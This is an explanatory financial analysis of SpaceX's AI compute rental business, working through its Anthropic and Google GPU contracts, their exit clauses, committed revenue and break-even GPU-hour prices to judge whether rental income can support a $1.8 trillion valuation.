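# Whether AI compute rental revenue can sustain a company's valuation when it depends on scarce access to GPUs

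## How renting out GPUs earns money and what a valuation must explain

Compute rental companies sell the use of AI chips that they own or lease. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run most AI models, and customers usually pay a fixed monthly fee. Developers want more chips, electricity and finished data centers than suppliers can provide, so companies that already have all three can charge high rents, and investors have to judge what those rents are worth.

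SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, is the clearest case. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok chatbot, and in June it sold shares to the public for the first time. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $135 a share for about 556 million shares, or $75 billion. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the company's value in July at about $1.8 trillion. By then Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to roughly 325,000 GPUs, and Google had agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000. The two contracts come to about $26 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

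Tunguz (2026) took the 2025 results of SpaceX's three segments from its S-1, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public:

| Segment, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink (satellite internet) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Space (launches) | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
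| AI | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

The AI segment took 61% of the company's capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, but brought in 17% of the revenue. Rental has since increased the segment's revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported third-quarter AI revenue of $7.56 billion, more than Starlink's, although the segment also includes Grok and the social network X. The $1.8 trillion valuation is still about 96 times the company's 2025 revenue, so it depends on expected future income, and rental is now a large part of the evidence for that income.

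### What a customer rents, and why

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working together as one machine, so a company that rents out GPUs also supplies fast networking between them, data storage, cooling, electricity, a building, and the staff and software that find and replace failing machines. CoreWeave, the best-known company whose main business is renting out GPUs, had 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The usual unit for comparing prices is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour.

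"Rental" is a slightly loose word here. CoreWeave accounts for its contracts as services because the customer generally has no claim on particular machines. CoreWeave decides which servers do the work, as long as it meets the agreed standard of quality and availability. Because customers pay for working capacity, CoreWeave may lose revenue or owe them credits if capacity arrives late or fails too often.

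The biggest customers are AI developers. CoreWeave counts nine of the ten leading model providers among its users. Smaller companies also reserve capacity. On the February 2026 earnings call (MarketBeat, 2026), CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, named among these customers the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, the image and video companies Midjourney and Runway, and the online retailer Mercado Libre. Large cloud companies rent too. Google sells computing to others and still went to SpaceX for more, which is good evidence of a shortage, but large cloud companies are also the customers best able to build their own capacity later.

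AI developers rent GPUs mainly to get computing power quickly. A large data center can take years to develop, and a developer without enough chips to serve its users loses business in the meantime. Sean Cray, a senior analyst at the credit-rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge a premium to customers who need computing power immediately. xAI had brought the first large cluster at Colossus, its Memphis data-center complex, online in 122 days by converting an existing factory. Renting also means the developer doesn't have to buy the chips or risk owning them when better ones appear.

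SpaceX had spare capacity because Grok did not fill it, while Anthropic had more users than it could serve. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, cites estimates from Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, that Grok was generating less than $1 billion of revenue a year in May 2026 and Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion.

### Contracts and sellers

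With *on-demand* rental, the customer pays for what it uses and can stop at any time. CoreWeave bills these customers monthly, after they have used the service. The seller bears the risk that its machines sit idle, but gains if prices rise.

*Reserved capacity* means the seller sets aside a stated amount of computing for one customer over a stated period. Most reservations at CoreWeave are also *take-or-pay*, meaning the customer pays for the reserved amount whether or not it uses it. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave's committed contracts averaged about five years in length. The length matters to lenders because a contract that obliges a creditworthy customer to pay for years can serve as security for a loan. CoreWeave borrows against such contracts to buy the chips needed to fulfil them.

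The length of a customer's obligation to pay matters as much as the size of the fee, so a fixed fee alone does not make income secure. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic runs to May 2029, but either side may end it on 90 days' notice, according to the S-1 passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Google's contract has a similar clause, though it can be used only after December 31, 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*).

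The same contract can be measured in several ways. The *headline value* is the monthly fee multiplied by the full term, assuming nobody leaves early. The "nearly $45 billion" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is an example. *Committed revenue* is what the customer must pay even if it gives notice on the first permitted date. *Backlog* is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned, and each company defines it for itself. CoreWeave reported a backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025 but only $60.7 billion of "remaining performance obligations", the measure in its audited accounts. A *run rate* is one month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. The $26 billion for SpaceX is a run rate of contracted fees and does not show how many years they will last.

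Sellers differ in why they own chips and in how they pay for them:

- General cloud companies, or hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing of every kind to a very wide range of customers. They can pay for new data centers from the cash that their existing businesses produce.
- Neoclouds such as CoreWeave mainly rent out GPUs. They have no older business of that size to draw on, so they depend on lenders, shareholders and, increasingly, customers who pay in advance.
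- Some companies bought chips for their own AI work and rent out what they do not need. SpaceX is the largest example. Meta was in talks in July 2026 to become another, with Anthropic as the customer, in a deal worth up to $10 billion over two years.

An owner that can use its chips itself has a fallback that a neocloud lacks. If a tenant leaves, SpaceX can train Grok on the chips. But SpaceX may also want them back while the tenant is still paying, and using them for Grok would then have to earn at least as much as the rent did.

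### One dollar of rent

A valuation should be based on the cash left for investors after the company has paid for everything needed to earn its revenue, not on the revenue itself. The difference is large in compute rental because the business requires so much spending. CoreWeave is the clearest example, since rental is nearly all it does. The table gives each line of its 2025 accounts as a percentage of its $5.13 billion revenue.

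| CoreWeave, 2025 | Amount | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,131 million | $1.00 |
| Running costs: data-center rent, power, staff, sales, administration | about $2,880 million | 56 cents |
| Depreciation of servers, networking and software | about $2,300 million | 45 cents |
| Operating loss | $46 million | −1 cent |
| Net interest | $1,229 million | 24 cents |
| Other gains and a tax benefit | $108 million | +2 cents |
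| Net loss | $1,167 million | −23 cents |

*Depreciation* is the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its assumed useful life. If a server costs $300,000 and the owner expects it to last five years, the charge is $60,000 a year, although the owner paid the full price when it bought the server. After running costs, CoreWeave had 44 cents left from each dollar of revenue, and depreciation took all of that. The business roughly broke even before interest, which then produced a large loss. A profitable company would also pay tax, but CoreWeave's losses gave it a small tax benefit.

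Shares granted to employees made up about 12 cents of CoreWeave's running costs per dollar of revenue, compared with less than 2 cents in 2024, before it listed on the stock market. Without those grants, it would have made an operating profit of about 11 cents per dollar, which would still have covered less than half of the interest. Growth has not yet made the company profitable. In the third quarter, it had 23 cents of interest and a loss of 19 cents per dollar on revenue of $3.66 billion, based on figures in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

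*Free cash flow* is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. CoreWeave's operations brought in 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. This was far better than its net loss, partly because depreciation uses no cash in the year it is charged and partly because some customers paid up front. CoreWeave then spent $10.3 billion on equipment and buildings, about $2.00 per dollar of revenue, which left free cash flow of about minus $1.41 per dollar of revenue. Most of that spending went on capacity for future customers, so the negative figure does not prove that the existing chips lose money, but CoreWeave needs outside money to cover the difference. The gap was $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

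SpaceX's rental business looked much more profitable at first. In May 2026, before SpaceX had disclosed the fee, Chkaiban estimated for Roytburg that the Anthropic deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year and more than $2.5 billion of cash profit. The estimated margin was so high because SpaceX had already paid for the data center, which left electricity and a small staff as the main costs. Leaving out the money already spent makes sense when deciding whether to rent out idle chips. But a valuation over ten or twenty years must include the cost of new chips, because the current ones age and SpaceX will have to replace them to keep collecting rent.

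### Why the length of the income matters so much

*Present value* is what future cash is worth today, after discounting for time and risk. An investor who requires a return of 10% a year will pay about $909 million today for $1 billion due in one year, because $909 million invested at 10% grows to $1 billion. The same sum due in two years is worth about $826 million. In general, a yearly income *C* that lasts *n* years, discounted at a rate *r*, is worth

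PV = C/(1 + r) + C/(1 + r)² + … + C/(1 + r)ⁿ

With *C* at $1 billion and *r* at 10%, two years of income are worth $1.74 billion, while twenty years are worth $8.51 billion, nearly five times as much. An investor who sees only the first year's accounts cannot tell the two streams apart.

Risk also lowers the value, especially for the longer income stream. At a required return of 15%, two years of income are still worth $1.63 billion, but the value of twenty years falls to $6.26 billion. The $1 billion must also be free cash flow. A rental company can collect it for twenty years only if it replaces its chips several times, and the cost of those replacements must be subtracted first.

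*Reverse valuation* runs the calculation backwards, starting from the market price to work out what future results would justify it. At a required return of 10%, an income that never grows and never ends is worth ten times its yearly amount. A value of $1.8 trillion would therefore require $180 billion of free cash flow every year, forever. Investors in SpaceX expect growth, so they can accept much less in the early years, but they then need more later.

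### The two positions

Cray gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a more hopeful view. He sees rental as bringing in money now from data centers that SpaceX has already built, and as giving investors a proven path to profit in AI that does not depend on Grok catching up with its rivals. SpaceX can move the chips freely between outside customers and its own projects, and Cray expects other customers to be interested because developers are racing to secure capacity. SpaceX was in talks with the Pentagon in July. On this view, rental is a lasting business whose profits help pay for plans that may not earn money for many years, such as orbital data centers and a colony on Mars.

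By the same argument, if investors accept SpaceX as a "fourth hyperscaler", they may value it like Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, whose shares trade at roughly twice the multiple of expected earnings that Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's do. In Roytburg, Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, doubted that the change would be easy. Governments and large companies choose data centers mostly by location, considering energy costs and what happens if something fails, and one huge site in Memphis does not replace Amazon's worldwide network. This is a fair objection to comparing SpaceX with Amazon, but a weaker one to renting to a few AI developers, who have already shown that they will use a site in Memphis.

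Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the opposing worry with Quiroz-Gutierrez. The 90-day clause that lets SpaceX take its chips back also lets customers leave if cheaper capacity appears. Tayur asked whether the rental was "a one-off thing" outside SpaceX's main business or would become a permanent part of it. If the worry is justified, the income is a temporary gain from a shortage, which high rents help end by attracting new sellers. Meta's talks with Anthropic fit that account, as does Stargate, the large network of data centers that OpenAI is building with partners.

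Recent evidence supports both sides. In August 2026, Intrator said that CoreWeave's prices for the newest Nvidia chips were "setting new highs" (Fortune, 2026) and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. Three months later, an analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) called the company "a structurally challenged business", in a quarter when its revenue had risen 168%. Both statements can be true, because a company can charge high prices today and still earn weak profits after interest or face lower prices later. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management gave the Anthropic deal an 80% chance of still existing after two years. That offers limited reassurance, because the first two years make up only about a fifth of the value of a twenty-year income.

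In a middle case, customers could keep renting for decades while the profit disappears. The *break-even price* is the price per GPU-hour that covers running costs, the cost of the hardware and a normal return on capital. The *scarcity premium* is whatever the customer pays above that price. If new supply removes the premium, SpaceX keeps its customers and most of its revenue, but the business adds little to the company's value beyond what SpaceX spent on the chips.

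To choose between these outcomes, one must first find out how much customers are contractually bound to pay. The next questions are what a GPU earns after its costs, how much of the rent is a scarcity premium, and how long the shortage behind that premium can last. The customers' and owner's finances come next, because even a long shortage is of little use if the customers run out of money or the owner cannot carry its debt. The distant plans need a separate valuation, because rental income can help to fund them without making them any more likely to work. One can estimate what rental contributes to SpaceX's $1.8 trillion valuation, and judge whether it can sustain a valuation of that size, only after these steps.

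## How much of the contracted revenue is committed

SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google run into 2029, but either side can end them much sooner. To find out how much of the income is secure, an investor has to work out what each customer must pay before it can first leave. The calculation takes five steps:

1. Multiply the full monthly fee by the number of months in the contract. The result is the headline value.
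2. Lower the fee for any months in which the seller is still bringing the capacity online, a period known as the *ramp*.
3. Find the first date on which either side may give notice.
4. Add the notice period, and leave out every payment due after it ends.
5. Check what the customer owes if the seller delivers the capacity late.

As a formula,

committed revenue = R + F × m

where R is the total of the reduced fees during the ramp, F is the full monthly fee, and m is the number of full-fee months before the earliest possible exit.

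### The terms of mid-2026

Anthropic's fee is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, reduced in May and June 2026, according to the passage from SpaceX's May S-1 that Willison quotes. Anthropic would pay the full fee for 35 of the 37 months, so the contract's headline value is at least $43.75 billion. It would be $46.25 billion if the first two months were also at the full fee.

The May passage includes no minimum period. Under that passage alone, either side could have given notice on the first day and left three months later, after two reduced payments and one full one. In June, SpaceX added that the right to leave on 90 days' notice begins only "after the initial three-month period", a change reported in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Counting from May, the first notice date fell in August and the earliest exit in early November. Anthropic was therefore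 committed to four months at the full fee, or $5 billion, plus up to $2.5 billion for the ramp, which is between 11% and 16% of the headline value.

Musk described the deal differently in a post on X on May 28, calling it a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". If the 180 days include the notice period, this matches the June prospectus. If the notice period follows them, as "thereafter" suggests, Anthropic was committed for 270 days, until about the end of January 2027, and owed between $8.75 billion and $11.25 billion. The prospectus is the better guide, since SpaceX filed it after the post and is legally responsible for its contents. Either way, Musk was playing down the length of the deal. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), he also wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

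Google's contract is for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, a headline value of $30.4 billion over 33 months. From 2027, Google can leave on 90 days' notice (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Notice given on January 1, 2027 would end the contract around April 1, after six payments totaling $5.5 billion, or 18% of the headline value.

Late delivery could reduce that amount, because Google's first notice date is a fixed calendar date. If SpaceX handed over the capacity two months late and the fee began only then, Google could still leave around April 1, owing four payments, or $3.7 billion. If the contract moved the notice date back along with the delivery, SpaceX would still collect the full $5.5 billion, only later. Whether the notice date moves with delivery also matters in any new contract for capacity that SpaceX has yet to build. Deutsche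 Bank analysts warned in November that SpaceX's computing projects in Texas might run late, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report.

SpaceX's contract with its third known customer, the AI start-up Reflection AI, has a similar exit clause, so the committed revenue is probably also a small part of the contract's headline value.

### Which reading fits SpaceX's own figure

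In August, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of contracted sales and $1.6 billion of revenue so far from the computing agreements it signed in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). ICTbusiness reported that the customers included Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI. The table shows how much the Anthropic and Google contracts would add to a total of contracted sales under each reading of the Anthropic terms.

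| How long Anthropic must stay | Anthropic | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (May wording alone) | $1.3–3.8 billion | $5.5 billion | $6.8–9.3 billion |
| Six months (June prospectus) | $5.0–7.5 billion | $5.5 billion | $10.5–13.0 billion |
| Nine months (Musk's post, read literally) | $8.8–11.3 billion | $5.5 billion | $14.3–16.8 billion |
| Full term for both customers | $43.8–46.3 billion | $30.4 billion | $74.1–76.6 billion |

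The $14.1 billion fits committed revenue and is far below the headline value. It is slightly above the range for six months, a difference that Reflection AI and any smaller customers could account for, and just below the range for nine months. If SpaceX had already subtracted the $1.6 billion it had earned, the original total would have been $15.7 billion, which fits nine months well. The figure is therefore not enough to determine how long Anthropic had to stay, but it is too low for SpaceX to have counted payments through 2029.

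SpaceX's total backlog also suggests that only part of the contracts' full value is committed. The backlog for the whole company was $47.5 billion at the end of the second quarter (Bavto, 2026), while the full terms of the Anthropic and Google contracts alone would have come to more than $74 billion. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the company had contracted another $6.7 billion of computing revenue in the first weeks of the third quarter. That amount and Bloomberg's "nearly $45 billion" for Anthropic probably measure different things, so adding them would be misleading.

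### The amended Anthropic agreements

The contract grew quickly after June. According to 龙, in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September that put the ceiling on its spending with SpaceX at $84.5 billion, most of it still cancellable on 90 days' notice. By the time Anthropic filed publicly in October, the ceiling had reached $120.5 billion.

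Anthropic's *S-1* gives the public terms, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes at length. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic expected to receive all of the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on. The two non-cancelable periods end in January and March 2027, after which either party may cancel the corresponding agreement on 90 days' written notice. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) gives the same ceiling, monthly fee and notice period.

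| Anthropic's terms | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Headline value | $43.75–46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| First notice date | August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |
| Committed revenue | $5.0–7.5 billion from the start | at most $18.6 billion from December 2026 |

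The $18.6 billion covers six months, December through May, at $3.1 billion a month, or about 15% of the ceiling. It is an upper limit for those exit dates because one of the two agreements can end almost two months before the other. The exact figure can't be calculated because Anthropic did not publish how the monthly fee is split between the agreements.

The exit dates are also uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that the non-cancelable periods end at the beginning of January and March. If they end on the last day of those months, each exit comes about a month later, and the upper limit rises to seven months' fees, or $21.7 billion. That would still be a small share of the ceiling, at 18%.

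It is uncertain whether Anthropic's payments will reach the ceiling. At $3.1 billion a month, the 30 months from December 2026 through May 2029, the end date in the June terms, come to $93 billion. Even if Anthropic had paid that fee every month since May 2026, the total would be $114.7 billion, $5.8 billion short of the ceiling. If it had paid only $1.25 billion in each month before December 2026, the total would fall $18.75 billion short. Either the agreements now run later into 2029, or Anthropic has set a ceiling that it does not expect to reach. Cape Fear Advisors concludes that the filing allows both explanations.

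Anthropic pays about two and a half times as much per month as under the June terms because it is taking more capacity. Without the number of GPUs, the higher fee doesn't show whether the price per GPU has risen.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, gives a reason to take the exit dates seriously. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that Anthropic had received $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a cost "significantly" above that of its multi-year contracts. Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors therefore assumes that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first. This is a reasonable reading of Anthropic's incentives, but Anthropic can't leave SpaceX until it has replacement capacity, and a good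 part of that capacity still depends on other companies' financing and permits.

Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and it cannot cancel most of the contracts, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Its short commitment to SpaceX is unusual among its contracts with suppliers.

### How far SpaceX depends on one customer

SpaceX has argued that its business does not depend on Anthropic. On May 29, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether the company had considered filing the Anthropic agreements with its prospectus, which would have made much of their text public. Companies generally need not file contracts they sign in the ordinary course of business, but exceptions include contracts on which the business is "substantially dependent".

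According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers replied three days later that if Anthropic left, SpaceX could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage, or use it for its own models. They also considered the 90-day exit right inconsistent with substantial dependence.

The amended agreements keep the exit right, so that point still applies. The point about redeployment holds only while computing is scarce. A customer is most likely to leave when computing has become cheap and plentiful, which is also when SpaceX would find it hardest to replace the lost rent. The reply is also awkward for investors, because SpaceX kept the agreements private by stressing how easily they could end, while a high valuation of the rental business requires them to last.

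Anthropic's share of revenue has also grown since then. SpaceX's accounts identify its largest customers by letter instead of name. "Customer B" provided 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% in the third, according to figures Cape Fear Advisors took from SpaceX's quarterly reports. Total third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion, so Customer B paid about $5.0 billion, equal to two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. At the end of the quarter, a single customer owed 27.7% of all the money due to SpaceX.

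*Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic in October, which would make Anthropic a bigger customer than the US government. SpaceX has not confirmed this, but the payments are consistent with it. Customer B paid an average of $1.7 billion a month, between the old monthly fee of $1.25 billion and the new one of $3.1 billion, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering capacity. Its payments for the quarter also match the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that Anthropic reported for the same period.

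If Customer B is Anthropic, two refinements to the committed figure become possible:

- The $120.5 billion ceiling includes months that Anthropic has already paid for. Those payments probably came to between $10 billion and $13 billion by the end of November. Measured against what is left of the ceiling, the $18.6 billion is about 17% instead of 15%.
- Suppose SpaceX delivers the remaining capacity two months late, and Anthropic goes on paying $1.7 billion a month until it arrives. SpaceX then collects $2.8 billion less before the earliest exit, and the upper limit falls to $15.8 billion.

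The dependence is likely to increase further. At the full fee, Anthropic pays $9.3 billion a quarter and Google pays $2.8 billion. If SpaceX's other revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would provide 43% of the total, and the two customers together would provide 56%. Both could be gone by the middle of 2027.

### An exit right that serves both sides

Besides taking its chips back for Grok, SpaceX can use the clause to give notice and offer the same capacity at a higher price.

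The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on a podcast in November that if new data centers became harder to build, SpaceX could end the agreement and sign a new one at two or three times the price, 凤凰网 reported. Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow construction by removing tax breaks. Musk replied that the clause could also work against SpaceX, whose revenue would fall if computing became plentiful and cheap, and that neither side would have grounds to complain.

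Musk's reply is the better description of the contract. Once the non-cancelable period ends, SpaceX gains by giving notice if the market price for the same capacity is well above the agreed fee, and Anthropic gains by giving notice if it is well below. Either company can reopen the price just by threatening to leave. The fee should therefore follow the market from 2027 on, with a delay of about three months, which makes the $3.1 billion in the contract a poor guide to what SpaceX will earn in 2028. Small differences between the fee and the market price will probably change nothing, because moving to another supplier takes work and finding a new customer takes time.

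Palihapitiya's version would also require Anthropic to pay SpaceX more than its current revenue. Twice the current fee would be $6.2 billion a month and three times would be $9.3 billion, but Anthropic's entire revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter. That revenue is growing fast, so Anthropic may be able to afford a large increase later.

The record so far favors those who expect the relationship to last. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice in August, but they signed for more capacity and set later notice dates. Google may follow. Kowalski reports that Musk says Google also wants more computing from SpaceX, though Musk has an interest in saying so. A customer who wants more capacity during a shortage may still want less once it ends. Committed revenue is what SpaceX receives if a customer leaves as soon as it can, so it isn't a forecast of what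 SpaceX will receive.

A forecast needs an estimate of how likely the customer is to leave. Take the amended Anthropic terms, treat them as a single agreement with a constant fee F of $3.1 billion, and assume six committed months followed by 24 months in which the agreement can end. If the chance of its ending in any one of those months is q, the expected revenue is

F × [6 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)²⁴]

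| Chance of ending in each month after the first six | Expected revenue, December 2026 to May 2029 |
|---|---|
| 0% | $93 billion |
| 1% | $84 billion |
| 5% | $60 billion |
| 10% | $44 billion |
| Certain to end at the first exit | $18.6 billion |

If the agreement has a 1% chance of ending each month, it has a 79% chance of lasting all 24 months, close to the 80% that Gene Munster gave the original deal over two years. An investor who shares that confidence would expect to receive most of the contracted revenue, while one who puts the monthly chance at 10% would expect less than half. The contract is the same, so their estimates differ only because they expect different things to happen in the market for computing.

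### How the usual measures mislead

At full fees, the Anthropic and Google contracts bring in $4.0 billion a month, a run rate of $48 billion a year. But from December 2026 on, the two customers are committed to at most about $22 billion, or five and a half months at that rate. A run rate can also be too low. Customer B's third-quarter payments come to $20 billion a year, compared with $37 billion at Anthropic's full fee, because SpaceX was still delivering capacity during that quarter.

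The ceiling on Anthropic's spending rose from about $45 billion in May to $120.5 billion in October. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) accurately reported in its headline that SpaceX "could receive up to" the larger amount, but people can easily drop those qualifying words when they repeat the number. In June, Anthropic was committed for about six months, and in October for about six months after full delivery, which is not much longer. Most of the increase in committed revenue came from the higher fee.

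SpaceX's $14.1 billion backlog appears to exclude the years in which customers can cancel, which makes it the most cautious of the three measures. But it may understate future revenue. After March 2027, if nobody gives notice, Anthropic will always be committed to the next three months' fees, or about $9.3 billion. A backlog that counts only committed payments would therefore fall as the non-cancelable periods run out and then level off, even if Anthropic stayed for years and SpaceX's revenue never dropped. CoreWeave's customers mostly sign take-or-pay contracts lasting several years, so the difference between its backlog and SpaceX's reflects contract terms more than demand for the chips.

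### Disclosures that would reveal a change

Investors may not hear promptly that a customer has given notice. US companies file a *current report* with the SEC when certain important events happen between quarterly reports. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX filed ten of these between its June prospectus and the end of October, and only one announced a major new agreement, its merger with the coding-tool company Cursor. SpaceX did not file one for its expanded deal with Anthropic. Since it treats its computing contracts as ordinary business, it may not file one when such a contract ends either. If Google gave notice on January 1, its contract could end before SpaceX published its results for the first quarter of 2027.

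Some of the evidence will come from Anthropic instead. These are the places to look:

- **Anthropic's table of future payments.** Anthropic left its table of obligations by year blank in October and filled it in for the November amendment. It shows $5.2 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors, who group these sums with longer-term commitments to suppliers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The totals do not reveal when the SpaceX agreements end. A separate line for SpaceX in a later filing would show how much Anthropic considers itself bound to pay.
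- **Anthropic's short-term computing costs.** These were $5.0 billion in the third quarter. A fall would suggest that Anthropic has begun to replace expensive capacity, possibly SpaceX's.
- **Customer B's share of SpaceX's revenue.** With Anthropic paying the full fee, this should rise from 34.5% to roughly 43% in the first quarter of 2027. A much lower share would point to late delivery or a lower fee, unless the rest of SpaceX had grown quickly.
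- **SpaceX's description of its contracts.** In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter, SpaceX described them as typically lasting three years, with a right for either party to leave on 90 days' notice. If it dropped the exit right or lengthened the notice period, committed revenue would rise even with no new customers.
- **New non-cancelable periods.** The companies have already moved the first notice date once, from August 2026 to January and March 2027. Another extension before those dates would add about $3.1 billion of committed revenue for every month.

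## What a rented GPU earns after its costs

Anthropic and Google can both stop renting GPUs from SpaceX within months, so SpaceX has to recover the cost of each GPU quickly. An investor can check whether it does by converting the monthly fees into prices per GPU-hour and comparing them with SpaceX's cost of supplying an hour.

### The prices in SpaceX's contracts

A GPU that a customer pays for around the clock provides 8,760 GPU-hours a year, so

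price per GPU-hour = (12 × monthly fee) / (number of GPUs × 8,760)

| Original terms | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| GPUs | about 325,000 | about 110,000 |
| Revenue per GPU per year | about $46,200 | about $100,400 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |

The fees are more certain than the GPU counts, which are approximate. If Anthropic had 10% fewer GPUs, its price would be $5.85 instead of $5.27. The $5.27 figure applies only to the original agreement, because the amended terms don't specify the number of GPUs.

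Google pays more than twice as much per GPU, most likely because it gets newer chips. Nvidia began selling its Hopper chips in 2022 and its Blackwell chips about two years later. A Blackwell GPU can do several times as much AI work in an hour as a Hopper, so a customer can pay much more for it and still get the work done more cheaply.

Anthropic's contract began with Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's Memphis sites. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for Grok. SpaceX tried to connect it to two other campuses more than 10 miles away and ran into delays in passing data between machines. The site also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites have only Blackwells.

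These problems matter most in training. Thousands of GPUs each work on part of a calculation and then exchange results before starting the next step, so the slowest chips and connections delay the rest. The work of serving users is easier to divide, because a small group of machines can answer each request. Colossus 1 was therefore worth more to Anthropic, which had more users than it could serve, than to a company trying to build one giant training cluster.

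Constantin concludes that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it could not make the site work for Grok, not because it had spare capacity. Both explanations are probably partly true, since Grok had too few paying users to fill the site with requests. If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX could fall back on using the chips itself, but that fallback is weaker because it would face the same technical problems at Colossus 1 again.

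Chip generation probably does not explain the whole price difference, unless Google's GPUs are newer than Blackwell. In July 2025, Musk said Colossus 1 had about 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 Blackwells. SpaceX's agreements also cover Colossus II, a newer site, so suppose the other 95,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs are Blackwells there. Anthropic would then have about 125,000 Blackwells and 200,000 Hoppers. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for each Blackwell, its fee would leave only $1.40 an hour for each Hopper. That is very low for a year in which CoreWeave's rents on older chips returned to levels last seen years earlier.

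Timing may account for some of the rest. Google signed on June 5, about a month after Anthropic, according to The Primer Desk (2026). On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported "increasingly favorable economics" with each new agreement.

The fees may also cover different things. One could include storage, faster networking or more technical support, while the other leaves some of these to the customer. Electricity alone costs too little to explain the difference of more than $6 between the two contracts. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, which costs around 14 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

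### The break-even price

The formula for the break-even price is

break-even price = (K × a + running cost) / paid hours per year

a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

K is the installed cost of one GPU, including its share of the server, network, building and power equipment. L is the number of years the GPU earns rent, and r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. The factor a converts K into equal yearly payments that repay it with that return, as a mortgage does with the price of a house.

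Suppose a GPU costs $50,000 installed and $4,000 a year to run, and investors require a 10% annual return. If the GPU earns rent for five years, it must bring in 26.4% of its installed cost, or $13,190, each year to repay investors with that return. Adding the running cost gives $17,190 a year. If the GPU is rented for all 8,760 hours of the year, the break-even price is $1.96 an hour. If it earns rent for only three years, the annual percentage rises to 40.2% and the break-even price to $2.75 an hour.

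SpaceX's spending gives a rough check on the $50,000. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $15.8 billion on AI computing while its capacity rose from 1.0 to 1.4 gigawatts, according to the call transcript. That is about $39.6 million per added megawatt, or $71,000 per GPU, assuming each GPU needs 1.8 kilowatts.

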